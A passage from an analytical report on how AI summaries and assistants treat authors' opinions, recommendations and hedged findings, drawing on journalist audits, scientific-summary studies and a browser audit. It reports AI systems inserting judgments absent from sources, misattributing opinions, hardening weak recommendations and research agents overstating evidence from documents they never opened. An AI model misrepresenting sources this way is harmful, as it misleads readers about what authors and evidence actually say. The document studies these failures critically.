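The summary gives the exact trial result first, and a reader who distrusts housing campaigners has no obvious reason to stop reading. It also keeps the condition, though vaguely. But a reader can't tell from "raises questions of fairness" how the author answered those questions. She might have concluded that the present arrangements are fair to tenants and unfair to taxpayers. "Supports public funding" could mean a small grant for the poorest tenants, whereas she wants the city to pay for everyone facing eviction. The sentence also doesn't connect its two halves, so the reader doesn't learn that she objects to leaving people to face a court alone,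 whatever the trial showed about their homes.

A stricter version, which minimizes opinion, would stop after the first sentence. Readers would learn the best-supported fact in the passage, but not that the author wanted something done about it.

A summary may be able to stay calm without either loss. In the browser audit, Xia and colleagues told the model that scored ideological bias to ignore views that a text only quotes or describes. The model could therefore have scored a summary as neutral even if it kept the author's own word, as in "the author calls this unjust."

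## The view that a summary should report judgments as the author's own

Attributing a judgment to the author, as in "the author calls this unjust," turns a normative claim into a descriptive one that anyone can check against the text. The summary keeps her harshest word without endorsing it, so readers who disagree with her can still accept the summary as accurate. A tenant's lawyer and a landlord's lawyer, for example, can agree that she called something unjust while disagreeing about whether it is.

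Reporting a judgment as the author's own serves almost everyone involved. The author's judgment stays in the summary, and the reader learns that it is hers and can weigh it by what he knows about her. The company providing the summary doesn't have to decide whether evictions are fair or hide that the author thinks they aren't.

Attributing a judgment to the author doesn't guarantee that a summary states it as strongly as she did. If she called a policy unfair, "The author raises questions of fairness" misreports her view even though it attributes it to her. So the view that summaries should attribute judgments works best when the summary also keeps each judgment at its original strength, adding a few words to show whose it is.

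### Rules for encyclopedias and newsrooms

Wikipedia has long had a rule of this kind. Under its neutral point of view policy, editors should not state opinions in the encyclopedia's own voice. They should attribute an opinion in the text to a particular source or, where justified, describe it as widespread. In the policy's example, an article shouldn't state that genocide is evil, but it may report that a named person called it the epitome of human evil. The rule therefore applies even to opinions that nearly all readers share. Editors also shouldn't present an uncontested fact as if it were somebody's opinion.

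The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public service media, set out similar rules for AI assistants in *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025). Under these rules, an assistant should make clear whether it is presenting fact or opinion, convey opinions accurately, and attribute them to the right person or organization. It should also signal when it adds a view of its own.

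The broadcasters count vague or misleading attribution as a failure, as well as missing attribution. In one of their examples, the AI search tool Perplexity explained why President Zelensky doesn't wear suits and quoted a "commentator". The commentator was a cousin of US Vice President JD Vance, which a reader would want to know. Attributing the judgment to "the author" in a summary of the tenants passage has a similar weakness. The reader learns that the judgment belongs to someone, but not whether she runs a tenants' charity or used to be a housing judge.

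### What journalists found in 2025

The same broadcasters tested how well assistants meet these standards. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 organizations in 18 countries put 30 questions about the news to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They asked each assistant to use the organizations' own reporting where possible, and 271 journalists rated the answers. The assistants had to find sources and answer from them, which is harder than summarizing one article that a user supplies.

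Of 2,709 answers, 45% had at least one significant problem, most often with sourcing. The journalists found a significant failure to separate opinion from fact in 6% of answers and a lesser one in another 17%. They also checked for editorializing, meaning words that implied a judgment absent from the cited source, and found a significant problem in 6% of the 2,221 answers that drew on their own organization. Gemini's rate was 11%.

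Some answers lost the attribution. When Czech Radio asked what NATO does, Copilot stated as fact that membership provides "the best security guarantees in modern history", though its source was an interview with a politician, Alexandr Vondra. Others added a judgment. ChatGPT called President Trump's methods for setting tariffs "simplistic, even flawed" and cited the Belgian broadcaster RTBF, which had used neither word.

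A third group of answers attributed an opinion to the wrong party, which is the most awkward kind of error for defenders of attribution. Asked whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator, Gemini wrote that "critics, including SVT" argue that he has undermined democratic institutions. SVT, the Swedish public broadcaster, had reported other people's criticism. Checking only for a reporting verb and a named source would miss this error. It is arguably worse than leaving out the attribution, because it makes an organization that is supposed to be impartial look partisan.

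A summary of a single article can also attribute a view to the wrong source. For example, it may credit a news report with an argument made only by a minister quoted in it. Defenders can reply that a wrong name is at least easy to catch, because readers can search the article for who said what, whereas an unattributed opinion gives them no name to check.

The broadcasters also count more than value judgments as "opinion." Copilot told Radio-Canada that the United States was imposing tariffs equivalent to those of its trading partners. The evaluator objected that this was the White House's account and that several economists had refuted it. How a government calculated a tariff is a question of fact, so the sentence needed attribution because it was disputed, not because it contained a judgment. The 6% figure therefore mixes disputed facts with value judgments and doesn't measure how often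 assistants mishandle normative claims in particular. The example also suggests that a rule about attributing judgments is too narrow, since a summary should attribute contested factual claims too.

The results also call for caution because the broadcasters were grading the treatment of their own journalism, and they want AI companies to change how they use it. The share of answers with a significant opinion problem ranged from 1% at one organization to 17% at another. Each organization rated only about 120 answers, and some journalists may have been stricter than others.

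The results are also old by the standards of AI. ChatGPT was running on GPT-4o at the time, and OpenAI has since replaced that model several times. Assistants were already improving. In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with any significant problem fell from 51% in its first round to 37% in this one. There doesn't seem to have been a later round. In July 2026, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (Advanced Television, 2026) still gave the October 2025 figures. The problem may persist, though. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes other audits in which chatbots got facts right but failed on context and judgement.

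### What developers' documents imply

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The February 2025 version included the principle "Assume an objective point of view", which Mowshowitz goes through, among others, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. A model summarizing the tenants passage could follow this principle either by replacing "unjust" with something milder or by reporting that the author used the word.

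OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* names five underlying values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

Two of the five core values in OpenAI's Model Spec seem to favour attributing judgments to the author. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), an honest and transparent model tells people the truth about its knowledge, actions and doubts, and supporting human agency means making people better able to understand, choose and act for themselves. A summary that states "this is unjust" without attribution could lead readers to think the model had reached that verdict, whereas "the author calls this unjust" leaves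 them to judge. This is an inference from general values, and OpenAI has not stated it as a rule about summaries.

What the Spec implies for authors is less clear. The human intent a model should be faithful to is mainly that of the user and the developer, within limits OpenAI sets, and someone whose article a user pastes into ChatGPT is neither. Her best claim probably rests on another of the values, care, which includes attending to the circumstances of people affected and following relevant professional norms. If careful attribution is a norm of journalism, a model that summarizes journalism arguably ought to follow it, though this too is an inference.

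Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models is more relevant to the question. Its honesty norms apply to sincere assertions, and it says that explaining what a religious teaching means to believers doesn't imply endorsing the teaching. On contested topics, it says Claude should by default prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, but should also be willing to make the case for a position it doesn't hold, in terms that people who do hold it would recognize.

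The last two requests could conflict in a summary of the tenants passage, because "unjust" is a loaded term but the author would not recognize her position without it. Attributing the word to her is the obvious way to satisfy both requests, since the word is then hers and not Claude's. The constitution's guidance is about how Claude should discuss contested topics generally, so applying it to summaries is again an inference.

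### Several authors at once

When authors disagree, a summary written in one voice has to blend their views or choose between them. Lee and colleagues' system for neutral news merged left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning reports into a single text. Deas and McKeown (2024), in *Summarization of Opinionated Political Documents with Varied Perspectives*, asked for two summaries instead, one for each side.

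The data covered 907 issues and came from The Flip Side, a publication that collects passages by left- and right-leaning commentators on an issue and adds a short summary of each side's position. A model received about ten passages in mixed order, without being told which side each came from. It then had to write one sentence on the left's view and one on the right's.

Six political science students rated summaries by three of the models and by The Flip Side's writers. They judged how well each summary captured the side's stance, what the stance was about, how intensely the side held it, its reasons, and how far the commentators agreed with one another. GPT-4o's summaries scored higher than The Flip Side's on all five, averaging 3.2 versus 2.9 on intensity and 2.9 versus 1.8 on reasons. However, GPT-4o's sentences were about twice as long, so they had more room for reasons.

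Deas and McKeown nevertheless conclude that all 11 models they tested struggled to represent the intended perspective faithfully. They base this on automatic scores, which were far lower for the models than for a baseline that copies a sentence from the passages. That comparison is harsh, because a copied sentence will almost always match its source. The scores were also erratic. One program gave 0.8 out of 100 to a summary of the left's view of a hearing and 94.4 to the matching summary of the right's view, although neither contained a noticeable error. The students' ratings are better evidence, and they suggest that a 2024 model could already report two sides' positions about as well as the publication's writers did. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4o, so these results are mostly of historical interest.

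The more lasting problem is that "the left argues" can present a single columnist's argument as the opinion of half the country. All the models drew most heavily on the first passage they received, and they often nearly quoted one or two commentators. "Some commentators on the left argue" would be more accurate, and naming the columnist would be better still.

Attributed summaries can also be milder than their sources. In one right-leaning passage about the Hollywood strike, the writer complained of a "ridiculously disproportionate percentage of minorities" in casts. In The Flip Side's summary, the right argues that Hollywood's troubles stem from its embrace of leftist politics. That may be fair to the other passages it covers, but a reader would not guess from it that one writer had complained about the number of minorities in casts.

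Attribution also cannot make up for a view that the summary leaves out. In the broadcasters' study, Copilot drew on an article about a radio debate between two opposing views of Chinese exports and mentioned only one of them. Naming the speaker would have improved the summary, but readers would still not have known there was a debate.

### Reporting verbs

Critics of attribution point out that the words used to attribute a statement are not always neutral. Wikipedia's style guide warns that "claim" can call a statement's credibility into question, and recommends verbs such as "said" and "wrote", which are almost always neutral.

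Unlike "says", "points out" commits the summarizer to the claim. "The author says that advice works, but she is wrong" makes sense, but replacing "says" with "points out" makes the sentence contradict itself. "Reveals" and "acknowledges" work the same way. A summarizer that uses one of these verbs for a value judgment endorses the judgment and loses the main benefit of attribution.

Gemini made this mistake in its answer about Orbán. In SVT's English translation, the answer ends with the statement that many commentators, including SVT, "point out" that he is gradually dismantling liberal democracy. "Point out" implies that this opinion is correct, even though the sentence attributes it to other people.

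Verbs also differ in strength. Deas and McKeown note that "praises" may express a stronger belief than "supports". In their examples, three models summarized the left's view of a plan to ask about citizenship in the 2020 US census. One wrote that the left "argues" that the plan was a partisan power grab, another that the left "perceives" it as one, and GPT-4o that the left "views" it as a partisan maneuver. "Argues" implies that the commentators gave reasons, while "perceives" makes the charge sound like an impression. The Flip Side's writer used "condemns", which none of the models did.

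The best reply is to use "says" or "writes" by default and convey the strength of the author's claim in the rest of the sentence. "The author says the city must pay" is stronger than "the author says the city could pay", though both use "says". A summarizer can save "condemns" or "urges" for authors who plainly did so. It should also apply the same standard to opposing sides. A summary in which tenants "claim" and landlords "point out" is biased toward the landlords, even if the rest of it is fair.

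Plain verbs like "says" make for dull prose, and they can be too flat for an author who is pleading or joking. But they rarely mislead readers, whereas livelier verbs do so more often.

### Deciding what to attribute

A summarizer that attributes judgments but states facts directly has to tell them apart, which is difficult with thick words such as "cruel" that both describe and judge. Even professional journalists find this hard. In the broadcasters' study, they answered "don't know" 123 times when asked whether a response was clear about opinion and fact, but only 41 times when asked whether it was accurate. They still rated more than 95% of the answers on both questions.

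Attribution works better than toning down for words that both describe and judge, such as "cruel". To tone down "a cruel eviction", a summarizer must work out which part of "cruel" is description and find another word for it. Writing "what the author calls a cruel eviction" avoids having to separate the description from the judgment.

A summarizer can also attribute a claim whenever it is unsure. This is usually harmless, since "the author says that 62 of 100 tenants kept their homes" is true even if nobody disputes the number. But "according to the author, smoking causes cancer" makes one of the best-established findings in medicine sound like a personal theory. To avoid this, the summarizer has to know which claims are contested, and the article may not make that clear. The difficulty then shifts from separating facts from values to knowing the subject. Current models know medicine fairly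 well, but they are less able to judge claims about a small trial that only this author has described.

### The tenants passage with attribution

For the tenants passage, an attributed summary might read:

> The author says that it is unjust to leave tenants to face court alone, and that the city should fund legal advice for every tenant facing eviction unless a second trial of such advice fails. She reports that 62 of 100 tenants who had advice in the first trial kept their homes, compared with 45 of 100 who had none.

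The attribution takes seven words ("the author says", "that" and "she reports that") and brings the summary to 55 words, four more than the original. As with qualifiers, the added length matters less when the source is longer, because one verb can cover several claims. Sometimes attribution adds almost no length. The Flip Side summarized one side's reaction to a Supreme Court appointment as "The right applauds Barrett's confirmation", where "applauds" gives both the attribution and the stance.

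The summary attributes the trial result as well as the judgments. A summarizer that has only this passage can't confirm the numbers, and by writing "reports" it can include them without vouching for them or suggesting that anything is wrong.

Now replace both verbs with "claims":

> The author claims that it is unjust to leave tenants to face a court alone, and that the city should fund legal advice for every tenant facing eviction unless a second trial fails. She claims that in a trial of legal advice, 62 of 100 tenants who had advice kept their homes, compared with 45 of 100 who had none.

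Nothing in this version is false, since she did claim these things. But the second sentence now hints that she may have got the figures wrong or made them up, and there is no reason in the passage to think so. The change does less harm in the first sentence, because readers already know that people disagree about what is unjust. Even there, "claims" suggests that the summarizer is unconvinced, which is itself an unattributed judgment.

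## Are recommendations and value judgments distorted more often than facts?

Developers would have a reason to work on judgments and recommendations first if models nearly always reported trial results correctly but often changed words like "unjust" or "should". If every kind of claim were altered about equally often, the problem would be summarization in general, and normative claims would need no special treatment.

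Nobody seems to have measured this directly. The two largest relevant studies are Peters and Chin-Yee's test of scientific summaries and Xia and colleagues' audit of browser summaries of political news. Their figures suggest opposite answers. The scientific summaries often changed findings but rarely changed recommendations. The news summaries kept most facts but often toned down slant and anger.

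### How often models broadened scientific findings

Peters and Chin-Yee used 200 abstracts, half from medical journals such as the *Lancet* and half from multidisciplinary ones such as *Nature*, plus 100 full medical articles. Ten models wrote 4,300 summaries of the abstracts, and three of them also wrote 600 summaries of the articles. Four of the ten, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2, were in wide use in January 2024. Peters and Chin-Yee tested the other six, including ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, in March 2025.

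Two coders recorded whether each text's statements of results included a broad conclusion, meaning a generic claim, a result in the present tense or a recommendation. A third researcher, who didn't know where the texts came from, independently coded 100 of them. Peters and Chin-Yee report agreement of 0.79 to 0.95 on Cohen's kappa. That is much higher than the 0.450 that two people reached when they sorted Reddit posts into fact, value and policy. Coders have less to disagree about with tense and quantifiers because these are visible in the text.

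On average, the odds of a broad conclusion were twice as high in the summaries of abstracts as in the abstracts themselves, but the models differed greatly. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. When the prompt only asked for a summary, 89 of LLaMA 3.3 70B's summaries contained one, as did 65 of ChatGPT-4o's, 46 of DeepSeek's, 41 of ChatGPT-4.5's, 40 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, 31 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and 19 of Claude 2's. None of the Claude models differed significantly from the abstracts, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet came close (p = 0.064).

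Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models tend to do worse. This is clearly true of ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3, but less clear for the other newer models, because the older GPT-4 Turbo produced a broad conclusion for 50 of the same 100 abstracts, more than DeepSeek or ChatGPT-4.5 did under the same prompt.

For the full articles, the study compared the models' summaries with those of experts who write for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The abstract describes this as "nearly five times more likely", which is easy to misread as five times as many summaries. Odds are the number of summaries with a broad conclusion divided by the number without one. If 30 of 100 expert summaries had one, the odds would be 30 to 70, and multiplying them by 4.85 would give about 68 of 100 model summaries.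 That is a large difference, but only a little over twice as many. The gap might also have been smaller if the models had been compared with press officers, who have more reason than these experts to make a result sound exciting.

Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* reported that a study found inaccurate conclusions in "up to 73 per cent" of cases. The 73% figure is for LLaMA 3.3 under one of three prompts. Under the same prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet introduced a broad conclusion in 8% of cases. "Inaccurate" also overstates the finding, because the study did not determine whether the broader claims were true.

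### Findings that became recommendations, and the reverse

These totals don't show which kind of claim changed. Peters and Chin-Yee published a breakdown by kind only for the four older models. The table gives their figures for findings and recommendations, as percentages of the 200 abstracts, for the prompt that simply asked for a summary.

| Change from abstract to summary | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | LLaMA 2 70B | Claude 2 |
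|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-generic claim became a generic | 15.5% | 25.5% | 26.5% | 6.5% |
| Generic became a non-generic claim | 6.5% | 8.5% | 10% | 6% |
| Finding became a recommendation | 1.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3% |
| Recommendation became a finding | 2% | 3.5% | 5% | 4.5% |

Models produced new generic claims in up to a quarter of cases but seldom turned a finding into advice or advice into a finding. On a quick reading, this suggests that summaries seldom distort recommendations.

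The percentages can't support that reading, because they are shares of all 200 abstracts, including any that contain no recommendation. LLaMA 2's 5% is ten abstracts. If 100 of the 200 abstracts contained a recommendation, LLaMA 2 lost a tenth of them, but if only 20 did, it lost half. Peters and Chin-Yee don't report how many abstracts contained a recommendation, so the rate at which models lose them is unknown. We know only that at least ten abstracts had one.

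For broad conclusions as a whole, their figures are enough to calculate the right rate, which is much higher. Of the 200 abstracts, 108 already contained a broad conclusion, so a summary could introduce one in only 92 cases. GPT-4 Turbo did so in 41, which is 20.5% of all the abstracts but 45% of those 92. The correction for recommendations would probably be larger, since abstracts mostly report results and many recommend nothing.

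The direction of change is more informative than the size. Across the four models, summaries added a generic claim 148 times and dropped one 62 times, so on balance they became broader. But they added a recommendation 19 times and dropped one 30 times, and all four models dropped more than they added. The recommendation counts are small enough that this could be chance, and the balance reversed for both GPT models when the prompt demanded accuracy. Still, the result counts against the idea that models turn everything into advice.

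"Became a finding" may also be too specific. The coders recorded whether each text contained any advice, so the last row would include both summaries that reworded a recommendation as a result and summaries that left it out.

The headline rates depend on verb tense. For each of the four older models, the number of summaries with a newly broad conclusion equals the number that moved from the past tense to the present. This is probably because generics are in the present tense by definition and advice nearly always is, so adding either also adds a present-tense claim. Coding for tense alone would have produced the same totals. Grawitch's complaint that a change of wording need not change the commitment therefore applies to the whole count, and a high total for ChatGPT-4o or LLaMA 3.3 does not show how those models treated recommendations.

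Some of the examples are also hard to classify. One abstract described its results as "supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet in secondary prevention". Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the diet "should be considered". The coders counted this as turning a finding into advice, though the researchers had come close to giving that advice. In another abstract, surgeons reported that an operation on leg veins "was safe and could be performed successfully". DeepSeek called it "a safe and effective treatment option", and the coders counted this as advice too, even though it contains no "should". Their reading is reasonable, since a doctor who reads that a treatment is safe and effective will probably take it as a reason to offer it. But "safe" is both a description and a judgment, and the abstract had already used it.

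The table doesn't include value judgments because Peters and Chin-Yee had no category for them. They coded only statements of results and excluded opinion pieces and commentaries. *FactSim* (2026) gives an example from outside science of a distortion that such a category might include. GPT-3.5 summarized customers' reviews of a pendant and included the claim that it was "recommended", which no reviewer had written. The model had inferred this from their general approval, turning a value judgment into a recommendation.

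### Tests on 2026 models

No one seems to have directly repeated Peters and Chin-Yee's test on models from 2026, so the old results may not apply to them. Researchers often assume that such results carry over. *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimated that 52.5% of the abstracts of papers evaluating AI generalize from a particular model to AI as a whole.

A preference for generic statements, one possible cause of the broadening, has persisted in a newer model. *Generics in science communication* (2026) compared how people and models judge generic statements of scientific results. The models rated them more highly than laypeople or scientists did, and ChatGPT-5 preferred them for reporting science, whereas the human respondents clearly did not. A model that rates generics highly may well write more of them, but the study collected ratings and didn't test summaries.

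The nearest follow-up is *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026), which studied agents that search the web and write long, cited reports drawing on many sources. For each conclusion in a report, one program searched the cited documents for support, and another looked for limits and counterevidence. An LLM judge then scored how far the conclusion went beyond the evidence, from 1 to 5, where 3 or more meant materially misleading. Gemini Deep Research scored 3 or more on 85 to 93% of its conclusions, depending on the set of questions, compared with 45 to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 23 to 32% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol. The Claude models had been the most restrained in 2025, so the ranking of developers may not last or may depend on the task.

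These rates are for agents citing documents, not for summaries. An agent can overstate a document because it never read it, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened only 2% of the documents it cited. That explains only part of the problem, because the share of misleading conclusions fell only from 61% to 51% when Singha Roy and colleagues gave Sonnet 5 the full documents and turned off web search. The scores are also disputable, since one human annotator agreed that a conclusion was materially misleading in only 62% of the cases the judge flagged.

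Some of the overstated conclusions were recommendations. When asked how AI systems can learn new tasks without losing old knowledge, an agent wrote that protection of the old knowledge "should be soft and probabilistic", although the documents it cited contained evidence that rigid protection works too. Singha Roy and colleagues also noticed more overstatement when the agent was asked which of two approaches was more promising, since it dropped qualifications to justify its choice. This suggests that verdicts may be overstated more often than plain findings. But the researchers didn't score the two kinds of claim separately, and asking an agent to pick a winner might lead it to overstate facts as well.

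Maida, Facciorusso and colleagues (2026), in *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses*, tested recommendations one at a time, as a study comparing types of claims would have to do. They took 59 recommendations from European guidelines on bowel endoscopy, wrote a short clinical case for each, and asked GPT-5.2 what to do. Three specialists then checked whether each answer agreed with the guideline and whether it was as firm as it should be. For example, an answer failed the second check if it used "should" or "must" for something the guideline only weakly recommended.

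Of GPT-5.2's 59 answers, 54 agreed with the guideline, but only 44 had the right firmness. The model expressed 38 of the 44 strong recommendations with the right firmness, but only 5 of the 15 weak ones. Someone checking only the content would have concluded that recommendations survive 92% of the time and missed that most of the weak ones had become firm.

However, the model answered clinical questions without the guideline's text in the prompt. A model given the words "weak recommendation" might keep them. The specialists also knew how strong each recommendation was before they judged the wording, and fifteen weak recommendations is a small sample. Most importantly, Maida and colleagues didn't test plain facts for comparison, so their result can't show that recommendations are distorted more often than facts.

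Tests that do use summaries tend to give one score for the whole text. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), human-written summaries were still more faithful than those of five recent models. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* (2026) reports the finding in its title for summaries of a medical consensus on knee rehabilitation, a type of document written to make recommendations. Neither result shows whether particular recommendations were distorted.

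### What the browser audit found

In February and March 2026, Xia and colleagues tested summaries as people get them by having Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet summarize political articles from 15 US outlets. They kept the 13,777 articles for which all three browsers returned a valid summary, for a total of 41,331 summaries.

To check facts, GPT-5.5 split each summary into sentences and compared each sentence with the article. On average, the article supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences and contradicted 2.5%. The other 14.7% included something that the article neither confirmed nor ruled out. Edge had the highest share of supported sentences, at 88.3%, and Chrome had the lowest, at 76.6%.

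Most of the failures were minor. An annotator read 880 sentences, found 163 faulty ones and judged that only nine contained an invented claim. In 38 cases, the browser had added correct background or picked up text from elsewhere on the page. The most common fault, in 51 cases, was wrong attribution, often because the summary had merged two speakers. For example, if one official said that a policy was legal and another said that it was wise, a merged sentence might attribute both claims to both officials. The frequency of this error is a problem for the view that summaries should attribute judgments to their authors.

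GPT-5.2 rated the tone of each article and each summary separately. Of the articles with an ideological slant, 30.8% received a more neutral summary, and 56.1% of the angry articles received a less angry one. Browsers rarely did the reverse, giving a slanted summary to 2.6% of neutral articles and an angry one to 2.3% of articles without anger. Fear was an exception, because 21.2% of fearful articles received a less fearful summary, while 11.7% of articles without fear received a summary with some. Whether toning down an article counts as distortion depends on one's view of summaries.

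The browsers gave a more neutral summary to 41.2% of pro-Republican articles but to only 22.6% of anti-Republican ones. The rates were almost equal for pro-Democratic (34.9%) and anti-Democratic (33.3%) articles.

Xia and colleagues read 20 articles and their 60 summaries to find out why. They noticed that writers often conveyed support through framing, emphasis and one-sided quotation, which are easily lost in a summary. Opposition was more often substantive criticism, which a summary has to include to describe the article. This difference alone would predict the same gap for both parties. But anti-Republican articles tended to focus on the criticism throughout, whereas criticism of Democrats was often a side theme in articles that mainly praised Republicans. The labels fit this account, since 27% of anti-Democratic articles were also labeled pro-Republican, while only 14% of anti-Republican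 articles were also labeled pro-Democratic.

The explanation is plausible, but it rests on five articles of each kind and doesn't seem to cover Edge. Edge neutralized 53% of pro-Republican articles and 24% of anti-Republican ones. It usually introduced its text as a "clear, concise summary", but it replaced "concise" with "neutral" for 6.6% of pro-Republican articles and 1.9% of pro-Democratic ones. Xia and colleagues accept that Edge may really be biased here.

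If they are right about the other browsers, then in general a judgment that an author supports with reported facts would survive summarizing better than one she conveys through her choice of adjectives. A summarizer given "The minister broke his promise on rents, which was dishonest" has an event to report and may include the verdict with it. A passing sneer would be easier to drop because it isn't tied to a reported event.

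The checks on the ratings were uneven. GPT-5.5's labels for factual accuracy matched human labels on 94% of the 880 sentences. For tone, the human check covered only 25 articles and their 75 summaries. GPT-5.2 agreed with an annotator about ideological slant 80% of the time, about as often as two annotators agreed with each other (79%), and most of its disagreements were by one point on the scale. It was much less accurate on the rarer categories. Its F1 score, which here weights rare and common categories equally, was 0.47 out of 1 for slant and 0.53 for anger.

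Rating errors can make a summary seem to tone down an article when it didn't. If GPT-5.2 wrongly labels a neutral article as slanted and then correctly labels its summary as neutral, the summary counts as less slanted even though nothing changed. Nobody knows how much of the 30.8% arose this way, but rating errors are unlikely to explain all of it because the results are lopsided and anger dropped steeply.

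### Why the two sets of figures don't compare

The audit's figures for how often browsers contradict facts (2.5%) and distort slanted opinions (30.8%) can't be compared directly, because the first is a share of sentences and the second is a share of articles.

Summaries in the audit's hand-checked sample had about ten sentences each. If a browser altered 4% of sentences regardless of their content, about a third of summaries that long would contain at least one altered sentence. Someone who measured errors per sentence for facts but per summary for opinions would conclude that the browser distorts opinions about eight times as often, even though it treats both the same.

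Xia and colleagues' data can also be used to support the opposite conclusion. Averaged over the three browsers, only about a quarter of the summaries were fully accurate, and the rest had at least one sentence that the article didn't fully support. By that count, facts do worse than slant or anger. This comparison is no fairer than the other one, because one harmless piece of background is enough to keep a summary from counting as fully accurate, whereas the slant of a whole text has to change noticeably before its rating changes.

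The two measures also assess different things. The accuracy check starts from the claims in the summary, so omitting a judgment does not lower the score. For the tenants passage, a summary that gave only the trial result would score 100%. The prompt also told GPT-5.5 to disregard references to the article's author and type, so a browser that wrote "the policy is unjust" might score as well as one that wrote "in this opinion piece, the author argues that the policy is unjust". The tone ratings apply to a text as a whole. A summary can become less angry because it omits a furious anecdote, even if it keeps the author's main judgment. It can also keep the same tone while changing "the city could fund advice" to "the city must fund advice".

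Researchers also differ in what they count as an error. *SciZoom* (2026), a collection for testing scientific summaries, reports that at most 0.4% of model-written statements contradicted the longer text they condensed. Peters and Chin-Yee found that up to 71% of summaries written with a plain prompt broadened the original claims. Both findings can be right, because a broader claim seldom contradicts a narrower one. For example, "Legal advice keeps tenants in their homes" contradicts nothing in the tenants passage but claims much more than the trial showed.

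Human raters may be just as lenient if their instructions allow it. Raters following the guidelines in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) should accept a sentence that omits details, uses broader terms or draws "appropriate generalizations", as long as the original meaning supports it. Much of what Peters and Chin-Yee counted would probably pass. If a study applied a standard like this to facts and a stricter one to judgments, judgments would appear to be distorted more often even if the models handled both equally well.

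### A test that follows each claim

To answer this question, a study would have to identify the claims in the source, check how the summary treats each one, and judge every kind of claim by the same standard.

The sources should be complete texts that argue for something, such as opinion pieces, policy reports, book reviews and research articles with their discussion sections. Abstracts are a poor substitute because they contain few recommendations and may already overstate the paper. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had an OpenAI model rate how strongly papers stated their main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion. The discussion tended to be the most cautious, except in the humanities and social sciences. A summary could therefore match an abstract exactly and still state the result more strongly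 than the paper's most cautious passage. With full texts, coders would have to record the weakest and strongest versions of each claim and accept anything between them.

Before seeing any summary, two coders would label each claim in the source as a plain fact, a hedged finding, a value judgment or a recommendation. They would then look for each claim in the summary and mark it as missing, intact or altered. A claim would be intact if the summary commits the author to the same thing with the same firmness. For altered claims, the coders would also record the type of change, such as softening, hardening, dropping a condition or turning the claim into another kind. They would separately record whether the summary attributes each claim to the author, so that people who disagree about whether "unjust" needs "the author says" could use the same data.

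The 13-word summary of the tenants passage is "Legal advice keeps tenants in their homes, and the city should fund it". The coders would mark the trial result and the recommendation as altered, the hedged sentence about arrears and the charge of injustice as missing, and nothing as intact.

Two rates then matter for each kind of claim. The mention rate is the number of claims that the summaries mention divided by the number in the sources. The intact rate is the number left intact divided by the number mentioned. With invented figures for 100 articles, the results might look like this:

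| Kind of claim | In the sources | Mentioned | Left intact | Mention rate | Intact rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fact | 1,000 | 300 | 270 | 30% | 90% |
| Hedged finding | 400 | 120 | 78 | 30% | 65% |
| Value judgment | 200 | 50 | 35 | 25% | 70% |
| Recommendation | 100 | 80 | 60 | 80% | 75% |

The summaries altered 72 descriptive claims and 35 normative ones, but only because they mentioned more than three times as many descriptive claims. Among the claims they mentioned, plain facts were more likely to stay intact than judgments or recommendations. Hedged findings were the least likely to stay intact, which would suggest that summaries distort claims mainly by dropping qualifications, and that the difference between facts and values matters little.

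In this example, 60% of all recommendations reach the reader intact, compared with 27% of plain facts, because summaries seldom leave a recommendation out. Only 17.5% of value judgments (35 of 200) reach the reader intact. An author who cares mostly about her proposal might be content with these results, but one who cares about her charge of injustice would not.

Even a study of this size would leave a lot of uncertainty. If the summaries mentioned 50 judgments and kept 70% of them intact, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 56 to 81%, and the true uncertainty would be greater because claims in the same article tend to be distorted together. Labelling mistakes would also make the difference between facts and judgments look smaller. If a fifth of the claims labelled as value judgments were actually facts, and 90% of those facts stayed intact, the intact rate for the real judgments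 would be 65% instead of 70%. Since careful readers often disagree about which claims are judgments, the study should report its results both with and without the disputed claims.

Prominence is harder to control for. A recommendation is often the point of an article, so it may appear in the headline and again at the end, while most facts appear once in the middle. This could make a summary more likely to include the recommendation and to state it correctly. To separate the effect of prominence from that of the kind of claim, the study could pair each recommendation or value judgment with a finding that the author stresses about as much.

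Tracing claims from the source to the summary would miss anything the summary adds, like the "recommended" pendant. The coders would also need to check each summary against the source and mark every claim that has no counterpart there.

Finally, skilled editors should summarize the same texts, as the *Journal Watch* experts did for the medical articles. If the editors also left only 75% of recommendations intact, the loss would probably come from shortening an argument, and developers could do little about it without making summaries longer. If the editors left 95% intact, the problem would be the models.

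## Do summaries remove hedges and raise certainty?

People strengthened scientific claims before language models did. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 leading UK universities with the journal papers they announced. The study rated causal claims on a scale from "associated with" through "might increase" and "can increase" to "increases". Of the releases about correlational research, 33% made a stronger claim than the paper did.

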